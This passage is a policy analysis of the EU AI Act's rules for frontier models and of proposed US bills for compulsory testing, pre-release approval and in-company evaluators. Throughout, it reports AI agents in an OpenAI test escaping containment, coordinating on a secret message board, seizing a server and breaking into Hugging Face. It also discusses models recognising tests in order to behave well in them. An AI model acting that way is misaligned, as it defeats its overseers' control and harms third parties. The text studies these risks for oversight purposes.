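Anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market has duties such as documenting how it works and publishing a summary of its training data. The safety duties apply only to models with "systemic risk", which broadly means that their advanced abilities could cause serious and widespread harm to health, security, basic rights or society in the EU.

A model can enter this class in two ways, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which reproduces the legal text. Tests and benchmarks may show that it has "high impact capabilities", or the Commission may decide that its abilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. *CHAPTER V*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the rules, lists criteria for the decision, including the number of users,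 the model's autonomy and the tools it can use.

The Act also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. California's threshold is ten times higher. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of such a training run at tens of millions of euros, which only a handful of companies were then spending. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can change the threshold as training becomes more efficient.

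A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that a model will reach it. Companies plan large training runs months ahead, so officials may hear of a model well before it is finished. Under the American executive order, developers can choose whether to disclose such a model.

### What developers owe and what officials can do

Article 55 sets four duties for developers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave); assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents without undue delay; and protect the models and the machines they run on from attack.

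The Commission alone enforces these duties, so developers do not face 27 national regulators. Its main powers are as follows:

| Power | When the Commission can use it | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Demand documents and information | To check compliance | 91 |
| Evaluate the model, if necessary through outside experts | If the documents are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risk | 92 |
| Require safeguards | If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk | 93 |
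| Have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | If necessary and appropriate | 93 |
| Impose a fine | If the developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently | 101 |

The Commission can impose a fine for negligence, without proving that anyone intended a break-in, which American prosecutors would have to prove under the CFAA. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). For Alphabet, with 2024 revenue of $350 billion, that would be $10.5 billion, 10,500 times California's maximum for a single violation. The €15 million maximum applies to any company with turnover below €500 million, so a well-funded start-up with few sales could still face a substantial fine.

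Even fines of this size may not be enough on their own. In the worked example at the start, a developer gained a net $0.3 billion a year by going without a safeguard. If its annual turnover were $20 billion, the largest possible fine would be $0.6 billion. The fine alone would make the safeguard worth buying only if the chance of a maximum fine exceeded 50% a year. An order to install the safeguard works better because it leaves the developer no choice, but the Commission has to know about the danger before it can issue one.

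Under an implementing regulation in force since 10 August, the Commission must let developers see the file and respond to preliminary findings before it fines them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. These protections are reasonable, but they slow down fines. A recall would do little about an open-weight model that people have already copied.

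### A voluntary code for binding duties

The Act's duty to "assess and mitigate" risk is vague on its own. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, explains in more detail how companies can meet it. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act's duties bind companies either way.

Article 55, as reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, lets developers "rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a technical standard. People often call this a presumption of compliance, although the Act gives a formal presumption only to those who follow such a standard. A developer that follows neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission that it has an adequate alternative. Signing a code gives a company a known list of things to do instead of leaving it to defend its own methods.

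Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code. Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Four of the six companies in Trump's accord, counting SpaceX through xAI, had therefore already accepted more detailed European safety commitments.

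The safety chapter asks a developer to take these steps before it releases a model:

1. Write a safety framework and give the AI Office a copy.
2. Examine at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; hacking; and harmful manipulation.
3. Decide in advance how to measure each risk and how much of it is acceptable.
4. Test the model, normally with independent outside evaluators as well as its own staff.
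5. Add safeguards and protect the model's weights from theft.
6. Go ahead only if the remaining risk is acceptable.
7. Send the AI Office a report justifying that decision, normally by the day of release.

Developers must also decide who is responsible for each part of this work. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) identifies four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the system works. The people who hold them need enough staff, money, information and computing power. These requirements are directly relevant to OpenAI's failure on 27 June, when the staff who had discovered the agents' message board could not stop the test. OpenAI had signed the Code about a year earlier, but signing it evidently did not solve the problem.

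The AI Office receives the final report, but none of these steps requires the developer to get approval before releasing the model. A drug company can't sell a new medicine in the EU until a public authority has authorised it. The AI developer also does most of the assessing and decides what level of risk is acceptable. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. It was still bound by its promise in the Code not to proceed with an unacceptable risk, but the company itself makes the first decision about which risks are unacceptable.

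As in California, a company under commercial pressure may draw that line where it is convenient. But if the Commission has the staff to judge a developer's methods, it can find that they do not meet the Act's requirements and demand better ones.

### Whether the Act covers a model still under test

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points to a similar exclusion in Article 2(8), on the Act's scope. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) makes the fullest case that this creates a loophole. If the duties begin only when a developer places a model on the market, they do not cover a prototype that nobody intended to sell and that escapes during a test.

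*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) takes the opposite view, arguing that companies can't assume a model is exempt because it stays in-house. Several parts of the Act support this. Article 55 refers to risks from the "development" of a model as well as from its sale and use. The duty to notify the Commission can apply before training ends. One of the recitals, the explanatory passages that introduce the Act, suggests that a model used only inside the company is exempt if its use isn't essential to a product for others and doesn't affect people's rights. A model that writes the code for a commercial chatbot might therefore be covered even if no customer used it directly.

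The Commission's guidelines may matter most. The Commission adopted them in July 2025, according to DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). They treat everything a developer builds from one large pre-training run (the first and longest stage of training) as the same model, so an unreleased prototype could count as a version of a model already on the market.

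Two kinds of model took part in the attack on Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol is easier to bring under the Act because OpenAI has released it. According to OpenAI's technical report, quoted by Andrš, the model with the "broadest confirmed role" was used only for internal research. It was taking a hacking test, which looks like research in the ordinary sense, so the Act probably didn't cover it unless it shared its pre-training with a model on the market. The strict duties may therefore have covered only some of the attacking agents, which is odd because they were working together.

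Article 2(8) creates another oddity because it does not exempt "testing in real world conditions". The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial outside a laboratory or simulation, which describes a planned experiment. OpenAI meant its agents to stay on isolated machines. A company that deliberately tested agents on the open internet could therefore have more duties than one whose agents got there by accident.

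If the Act applied, OpenAI had to report the incident. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the July incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Under the Code, a developer must send a first report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face incident on 20 July, so the report would have been due on 25 July. Bastians and Herbosch write that the company informed the AI Office.

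An earlier deadline may also have applied. On 5 July OpenAI's staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of one of the company's servers. If that was a serious breach, OpenAI's report on it was due by 10 July, the day before the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers. Officials could then have asked what the agents were doing, although they could not have compelled an answer until August.

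The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* quotes Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead on AI, as saying of the attack that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". OpenAI may still have told the AI Office, since developers report incidents to officials and not to members of parliament.

### Four months of enforcement

The European Commission's first tool of choice is "technical compliance dialogues" with developers, and it keeps formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough, according to its page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents developers. Companies with systemic-risk models got extra questions about Article 55. The Commission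 did not name the recipients, but Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that it left out some developers because it had already been in close dialogue with them.

The European Commission's tone hardened as more break-ins came to light. On 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, insisted that existing rules were adequate for rogue agents (The News International, 2026, *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?*).

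OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* confirms that officials asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed. The scientific panel contributed some of the questions.

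These requests are the clearest practical difference from the American federal approach. The Commission can fine a company for an incomplete or misleading answer and can then demand access to the model, whereas California's attorney general says he learned little from his subpoena of OpenAI. But lawyers quoted in the press dispute whether the Act covers internal tests, so a developer could challenge the most important questions. By early December the Commission had apparently opened no formal proceedings that could lead to a fine, and had not ordered any developer to change or withdraw a model.

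Four months is too short to call this a failure, but the AI Office is small for the job. Soares reports that it had 145 staff in July, with 34 in its compliance team and 38 in its safety team. Virkkunen had earlier put the safety unit at over 40 in a parliamentary reply, reported in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The Commission has asked for 38 more people, subject to the 2027 budget. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

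The Next Web reports that the AI Office and its outside evaluators also struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos, in the months before August. A formal demand should now be harder to refuse. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit, told Soares that the office should focus on the few companies with the most capable models, and that the first three to six months were "likely to set the tone for years".

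Political pressure may also restrain the Commission, because most of the companies it would penalise are American. After it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a separate competition law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Fear of retaliation might lead the Commission to keep requesting information instead of imposing fines. An open letter to the Commission argued that the regime's credibility depended on using penalties where appropriate.

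### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, and a version became law in 2026. The law postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, until December 2027, and until August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. It also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

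These delays applied to particular uses of AI and left the timetable for general-purpose models, including the most capable ones, unchanged. The official text marks each passage that the Omnibus amended, and Article 51 has no such mark, so the 10^25 presumption is unchanged. While the amendments were still being negotiated, Lawfare noted that the delay would not directly affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, and those powers began on schedule.

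### Whether the Act slows European AI

Business leaders have long complained that the Act holds Europe back. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, asked the Commission to delay it for two years. There is some evidence that European technology laws can have this effect. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, and that launches of new apps fell by half.

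That law applies to almost any app that handles personal data, whereas the AI Act's systemic-risk duties apply only to the few companies that can afford enormous training runs. The comparison therefore fits the high-risk rules that the Omnibus postponed better. Despite its complaint, Mistral signed the Code later the same month.

The timing also counts against blaming the systemic-risk duties for Europe's position. The duties began in August 2025, but Europe was already behind in 2024, when Stanford University's AI Index counted 40 notable models from American institutions, 15 from China and three from Europe. Drafts of the duties could have put investors off earlier, but Europe's other handicaps are easier to document. The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, warned in September that the Commission's plan for more cloud and AI capacity relied on funding nobody had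 secured and did not establish whether Europe could generate enough electricity for new data centres (EESC, 2026). Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, told The Next Web that Europe lacked "the capital to finance our own alternatives".

European users may also lose out if foreign companies withhold or delay their products. In 2024 Meta held back a model that could process images, blaming Europe's "unpredictable" regulation, but the dispute was mainly about data protection. No study seems to have isolated the effect of the Act's rules for the most capable models. On present evidence, these rules are a minor burden compared with the shortage of capital and power, though a badly drafted order to withdraw a model could change that quickly.

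### Whether it changes conduct elsewhere

A company that sells one model worldwide has good reason to test it once, to the strictest standard it faces, and some evidence suggests that this happens. Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI described in July how its safety, security and transparency work fits the Code. The framework OpenAI published in May covers the same four risks as the Code, including loss of control, which its older Preparedness Framework leaves out. The Code's list probably influenced the newer framework.

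Developers can change their documents more easily than their behaviour. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face a year after OpenAI signed the Code. The Commission could not yet impose fines at the time, so the break-in is weak evidence of how developers will behave now that it can. It does suggest that, before anyone could enforce the rules, they had little effect on the tests that mattered.

Other governments have passed laws with a similar structure. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) groups South Korea and Vietnam with the EU as places that regulate AI through product safety rules. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires developers of systems trained with at least 10^26 operations to identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life and to prepare for safety incidents. The science ministry can investigate and order corrections. But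 the maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A large developer would therefore risk much less by ignoring the Korean rules than the European ones.

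## Bills in Congress for compulsory testing and approval

The European Commission can order a developer to withdraw a dangerous model. Three bills before the US Congress in December 2026 would give American officials a similar power and create a new regulator in the Commerce Department. Congress has passed none of them. Their sponsors all want outsiders to test the most advanced models, but they disagree about who should do the testing, who should set the safety standards and whether a developer should need permission to release a model.

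### From one bipartisan bill to three

Proposals for compulsory testing predate this year's break-ins. In 2025, Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal proposed requiring developers above a computing-power threshold to submit their models to the Department of Energy before selling them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

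The FRONTIER Act grew out of a much longer House draft, the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the draft would have given a permanent legal basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests models. On 23 July 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the core of the draft as the FRONTIER Act, with four colleagues from both parties. The bill would have placed more duties on larger developers, including independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would also have let officials suspend a model's development or deployment in some cases, and would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk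 disclosures, according to Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best*.

OpenAI had announced its agents' attack on Hugging Face two days earlier. In August one of the sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, pushed to add rules on containing models (Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026)). Two other members had proposed a narrower rule in July, the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026)). Developers would need that ability to carry out an order to stop a system.

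Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Senators also proposed an AI safety board with access to new models for 45 days before release, 50% longer than the executive order's voluntary review. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected to that bill on 29 September, the day six companies signed the accord. A single objection stops the Senate from passing a bill by unanimous consent. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reported a week later that Cruz wanted a role for "independent judges" in AI safety and a federal standard that dealt with the patchwork of state laws. Compulsory testing could meet both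 conditions, but only in a bill that also addressed state laws.

The three December bills all leave stronger state laws in place. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, compare them on most of these points:

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
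| Regulator | New body in the Commerce Department | New body in the Commerce Department | New body in the Commerce Department, with powers for CAISI |
| Safety standards | No binding federal standards | The regulator decides what to approve | The government sets binding standards |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
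| Power to block | Officials can block a dangerous model | No release without approval | The Commerce Secretary can block a release |
| Use inside the company | Unclear; the July version let officials suspend development | Approval applies to release | Testing comes before internal use |
| Liability | No comparable rule reported | No comparable rule reported | Developers are liable for models' unintended actions against third parties |
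| Start | Unclear | Unclear | Emergency halts almost at once; most other measures after 18 months |

The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act addresses the gap in hacking law most directly, because a victim like Hugging Face would not have to show that anyone at the developer wanted the break-in.

The most restrictive bill, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would ban superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced development. The magazine Reason argued in November that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use. Casar now prioritises a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

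All three bills lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to take control of Congress that month, which should make a vote more likely. Trump could still veto a bill, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Maloy is the only Republican who has sponsored or cosponsored any of the bills.

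### Permission before release

Companies may sell most products until an official shows that they are dangerous. The MONITOR Act would instead require an independent organisation to test a model, and the developer to wait for approval before selling it. This difference matters most when there is little evidence about whether a model is dangerous.

Suppose that holding back a model would cost society $2 billion in lost benefits, and that the model would do $100 billion of harm if it proved dangerous. Release makes sense only if the chance of danger is below 2%, because 2% of $100 billion is $2 billion. If officials could block the model only by showing that it was probably dangerous, they would have to allow one with a 30% chance of causing that harm, at an expected cost of $30 billion. An approval rule would let them refuse it, but would also let a timid official refuse a model with a 0.1%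 chance, giving up $2 billion of benefits to avoid $100 million of expected harm. The public blames officials for disasters they allowed but seldom notices useful products they blocked, so officials will probably err towards refusal.

Experience with medicines suggests that approval delays depend heavily on staffing. In 1992 Congress let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 in 2001. The law also brought deadlines, which may have harmed safety. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, though the FDA disputed the analysis.

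A pill stays the same after approval, whereas a developer may update a model every few weeks or connect it to new tools. If every change needed permission, customers would wait for fixes as well as new abilities. If only major versions needed it, a developer could add a dangerous ability through a series of small updates. A workable rule would probably require new approval when tests showed a material increase in a dangerous ability, and allow other updates once the developer had notified the regulator.

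Approval under the MONITOR Act applies to release, so the Act could leave the same gap as the executive order for models that developers keep in-house.

Anthropic has pitched lawmakers a draft bill that sets a much higher bar for intervention. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the draft would override some state laws.

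Officials could hardly have shown an imminent risk on that scale from what OpenAI knew on 27 June, when its staff found agents using a secret message board. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today, and that it serves Anthropic's business interests. Anthropic calls its proposals "sensible policies". A narrow power is harder to abuse, and Anthropic had reason to care about that after the government restricted one of its models in June. But a threshold suited to an emergency shutdown is too high for routinely deciding whether a developer has tested its model properly.

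### Government evaluators inside companies

The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before staff or customers use them. In September, Schiff called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions he had heard (Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*), although his own bill relies on outside organisations for testing.

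The closest precedent is the inspection of nuclear plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at every operating American plant, where they walk the site, read records and question operators. It reassigns them after at most seven years so that they don't become too friendly with the people they inspect. An evaluator stationed at an AI developer could read monitoring alerts and agents' logs as they arrived. METR's researchers had only six days at OpenAI, after the event.

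Inspectors inside a company still need to act on what they see. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, Federal Reserve supervisors had 31 unresolved warnings against it, about three times as many as at similar banks. They had spotted many of the problems but had not forced the bank to fix them in time. The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt dangerous models. These powers could help, provided that evaluators could reach the Secretary within hours and had clear criteria for doing so.

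Inspectors must also work for the government in practice. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two crashes of the plane later killed 346 people. Delegation was only one of the causes, but it is a reason not to let an AI developer's staff run the tests while a government official only approves the results.

However, the SAFE AI Act's checks come before a model's deployment, while the July attack happened during a test. Models have also acted against real targets during government tests at Britain's AI Security Institute. Government evaluators would therefore need to watch the developer's experiments and run their own tests with the isolation that OpenAI's test lacked.

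### Limits on how fast capabilities grow

The SAFE AI Act goes further than the two competing bills by addressing the pace of development. Hashim and colleagues quote a provision that would let CAISI require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing a model. Another provision would let CAISI require "meaningful human oversight". Together, these could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.

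Models may help build their successors faster than anyone can check them. If the first new model took six months to build and each later one took half as long as the one before it, the fourth would take about 23 days, less time than a 30-day review. Real progress may not accelerate like that, because experiments take time and chips are scarce. But a regulator that reviews each model separately assumes it can finish before the next one arrives.

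Limits on computing power would be the easiest to check, because evaluators could count chips and meter electricity. However, a better training method can produce a more capable model with the same computing power. A limit on capabilities would address the danger more directly, but it needs a reliable scale. On many tests, a rise from 50% to 60% may represent a very different advance from a rise from 89% to 99%, and a test cannot measure further growth once models answer everything correctly. Requiring people to approve each major training run might be more practical, though it would fail if staff approved hundreds of agents' proposals without reading them.

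CAISI would also have to decide how much growth is safe, and nobody has a good way to calculate that. If it accepted whatever rate each company suggested, the limits would be as easy to weaken as the safety frameworks under California's law.

More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a July statement supporting an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. In response, members of the House proposed a more cautious bill that would have CAISI track how well AI can improve itself, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. Tracking would at least provide the measurements that a limit needs. International action matters because an American limit alone would not slow Chinese developers. *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk-intelligence firm RANE, makes a similar objection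 to the restrictions the Trump administration placed on new models in June, arguing that they could slow American innovation and hand Chinese companies a victory. However, a country can lead in AI and still be unable to control its own models, so the value of a lead depends partly on how developers use the extra time.

### Who asks for compulsory rules

OpenAI published its own request to Congress on 9 September. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, lists what it wants:

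- common rules for testing and independent assessment
- stronger cybersecurity
- clear incident-reporting rules
- compulsory monitoring for misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what developers intend
- prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls
- tests of alignment that a model must pass before deployment

The last item is close to prior approval, depending on who decides whether a model has passed. OpenAI's position on prior approval has changed considerably. According to CSIS, the company advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. The company's new request came after the summer's break-ins, and much of it matches changes OpenAI had already begun to make.

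A week later 20 organisations wrote to the Senate's leaders. They ranged from Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute to the conservative Institute for Family Studies. In their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they called for the government, "not AI companies", to set binding standards. They also asked for compulsory independent evaluations before both internal and external deployment, and for states to keep the right to go further. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to meeting these demands. The revised FRONTIER Act does not meet the first because it sets no binding federal standards.

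Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released six principles on 7 October. Under them, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, would write standards covering loss of control and agents escaping from tests. Government and outside testers would check models continuously, and independent auditors would confirm that developers complied. Earlier in the year Cantwell had co-sponsored a bill for voluntary testing standards, so she too has moved to a stricter position. The principles don't specify penalties, but a committee aide told Roll Call that they could be civil or criminal, depending on the violation.

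### Whether the largest companies would gain

Critics suspect that big developers want rules their smaller competitors can't afford. Stanciuc observes that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind. Some suspicion is reasonable. If compliance cost $20 million a year, a developer with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it, while one with $500 million would spend 4%. The smaller firm might sell itself to the larger one or stay out of frontier work.

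Congress can reduce that advantage by exempting developers whose models are not dangerous enough to need testing. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, defended the July FRONTIER Act partly on the grounds that it applied to only a handful of companies. But an exemption based on size alone would let a small developer skip tests on a model that could do as much damage as a large rival's. It would be fairer to base the duty to test on the model's abilities and to subsidise tests for firms that can't pay.

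OpenAI has an interest in its own proposals, but they could still be right, because a common rule could help both the company and the public. Who benefits more would depend on the details. A rule is more likely to favor established companies if they write the standards and choose the testers, or if passing a test protects them from lawsuits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a think tank's comments on a regulatory blueprint, argues that liability for severe harm, without blanket protection for companies that comply, would attach consequences to the other duties.

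### What a regulator would need

A testing requirement can't be effective unless the agency administering it is capable. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that CAISI would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. In 2024 Congress set aside up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. Britain had launched its equivalent the year before with £100 million.

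Compulsory testing would require relatively few people. Suppose that five developers each submit four models a year, and that ten people take six weeks to test each one. That is 1,200 person-weeks of work a year, or about 27 full-time testers. Keeping two evaluators on duty around the clock at each company would take roughly 50 more. The total of fewer than 80 would be well below the 145 people who worked at the EU's AI Office in July.

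Evaluators would be hard to hire because most federal salaries stop at about $200,000, and leading AI companies pay experienced researchers several times that. Congress could allow higher pay, as it has for some financial regulators. It could also arrange to borrow staff from the Department of Energy's laboratories, which have supercomputers and experts on nuclear weapons. Evaluators may go easy on a developer they hope to work for, so a ban on moving directly from evaluation to a job with a developer would be wise, although it would deter some good candidates.

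Outside testers could fill some of the gaps. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, argues that rules can't keep up with AI and that a competitive market of accountable verifiers would do better (Capitol Releases). Competition could improve the tests, but much depends on who pays for them. Anthropic's draft would let developers pay testers as long as the fee did not depend on the result. That is a weak protection, because a tester who fails a model may not get the next contract. Having the regulator assign testers would work better, as it did for pollution auditors in Gujarat. The Institute for Security and Technology seems right that, with only about five frontier developers to cover, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry from scratch.

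### What tests can and cannot prove

A test can prove that a model has a dangerous ability, for example if the model breaks into a well-defended computer. Failure is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, because the testers may have prompted it poorly or the model may have held back.

Rare behaviour is especially hard to rule out. If a model broke into real systems about once in 23,500 runs, the rate in Anthropic's tests, someone who ran 5,000 independent trials would have an 81% chance of seeing no break-in at all. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, a tester would need n trials, where

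1 − (1 − 1/23,501)^n = 0.95,

which gives n ≈ 70,400. If each trial used $50 of computing power, testing one model that thoroughly would cost about $3.5 million, and testing 20 a year would cost $70 million. Developers could easily afford that through fees, but it is seven times what Congress set aside in 2024.

Running more tests helps less if the model can recognise them. Suppose a model misbehaves in one real task in 1,000, but recognises nine tests in ten and behaves perfectly in those. Testers would see one failure in 10,000 tests and think the model ten times safer than it is. If it recognised every test, they would see no failures however many tests they ran.

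Evaluators inside a company could reduce this problem by studying how a model behaves in ordinary work, where there are fewer signs of a test. They could also deny it access to outside networks until they had observed enough of its behavior. Since no test can prove that a model is safe, a regulator should base its approval partly on whether the developer could contain a dangerous model that everyone had judged safe.

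### Political misuse of a power to block

The government has already restricted models without a licensing law. About a week after Trump signed the June order, the government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a ban the Brennan Center (2026) called chaotic. Later that month OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. The company said publicly that it did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default, as RANE reports.

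The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes a preapproval regime that is voluntary only on paper. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) describes the unpublished August framework in much the same way. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, adds that outsiders don't know whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could affect Britain's testers, who found some of the summer's most useful evidence.

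Hashim and colleagues therefore say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the administration already does. Formalising it would be a substantial change. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully create a compulsory permit system unless a new or existing statute allowed it. A refusal under a statute would also normally come with reasons and a right to appeal.

A statute would not remove the danger of political pressure on developers. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that a White House able to keep a model off the market could extract concessions from its developer and eventually use them to restrict speech. An official might demand that a chatbot criticise the President less, and a company with billions of dollars at stake might agree without telling anyone. Courts would probably strike down such a demand, but a company that had complied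 would have no reason to sue.

Congress could make abuse harder by letting officials refuse approval only for specific physical and computer-security dangers, and never for the opinions a model expresses. It could also require officials to publish their reasons, with secret details removed, and to log every contact with a developer during a review. An emergency order could expire after two weeks unless a judge extended it. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act promise "strong government oversight and due process" in Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). A deadline for ordinary reviews would protect developers from an official who delayed acting on an application. But if a missed deadline counted as approval, an understaffed agency would approve models it had not had time to test.

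## When requirements should become compulsory

Congress could require AI developers to test their models before a disaster happens, or it could wait and learn from one what the rules should cover. It faced the same choice over medicines twice in the twentieth century, and both times it acted only after a disaster.

### From false labels to proof of safety

The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 punished companies that sold adulterated or mislabelled medicines, but it didn't require any testing. In 1912 Congress added a ban on false claims of a cure, which applied only if the seller intended to defraud the buyer. Prosecutors found that intent hard to prove, and they would have the same difficulty proving intent in a case over the July break-in.

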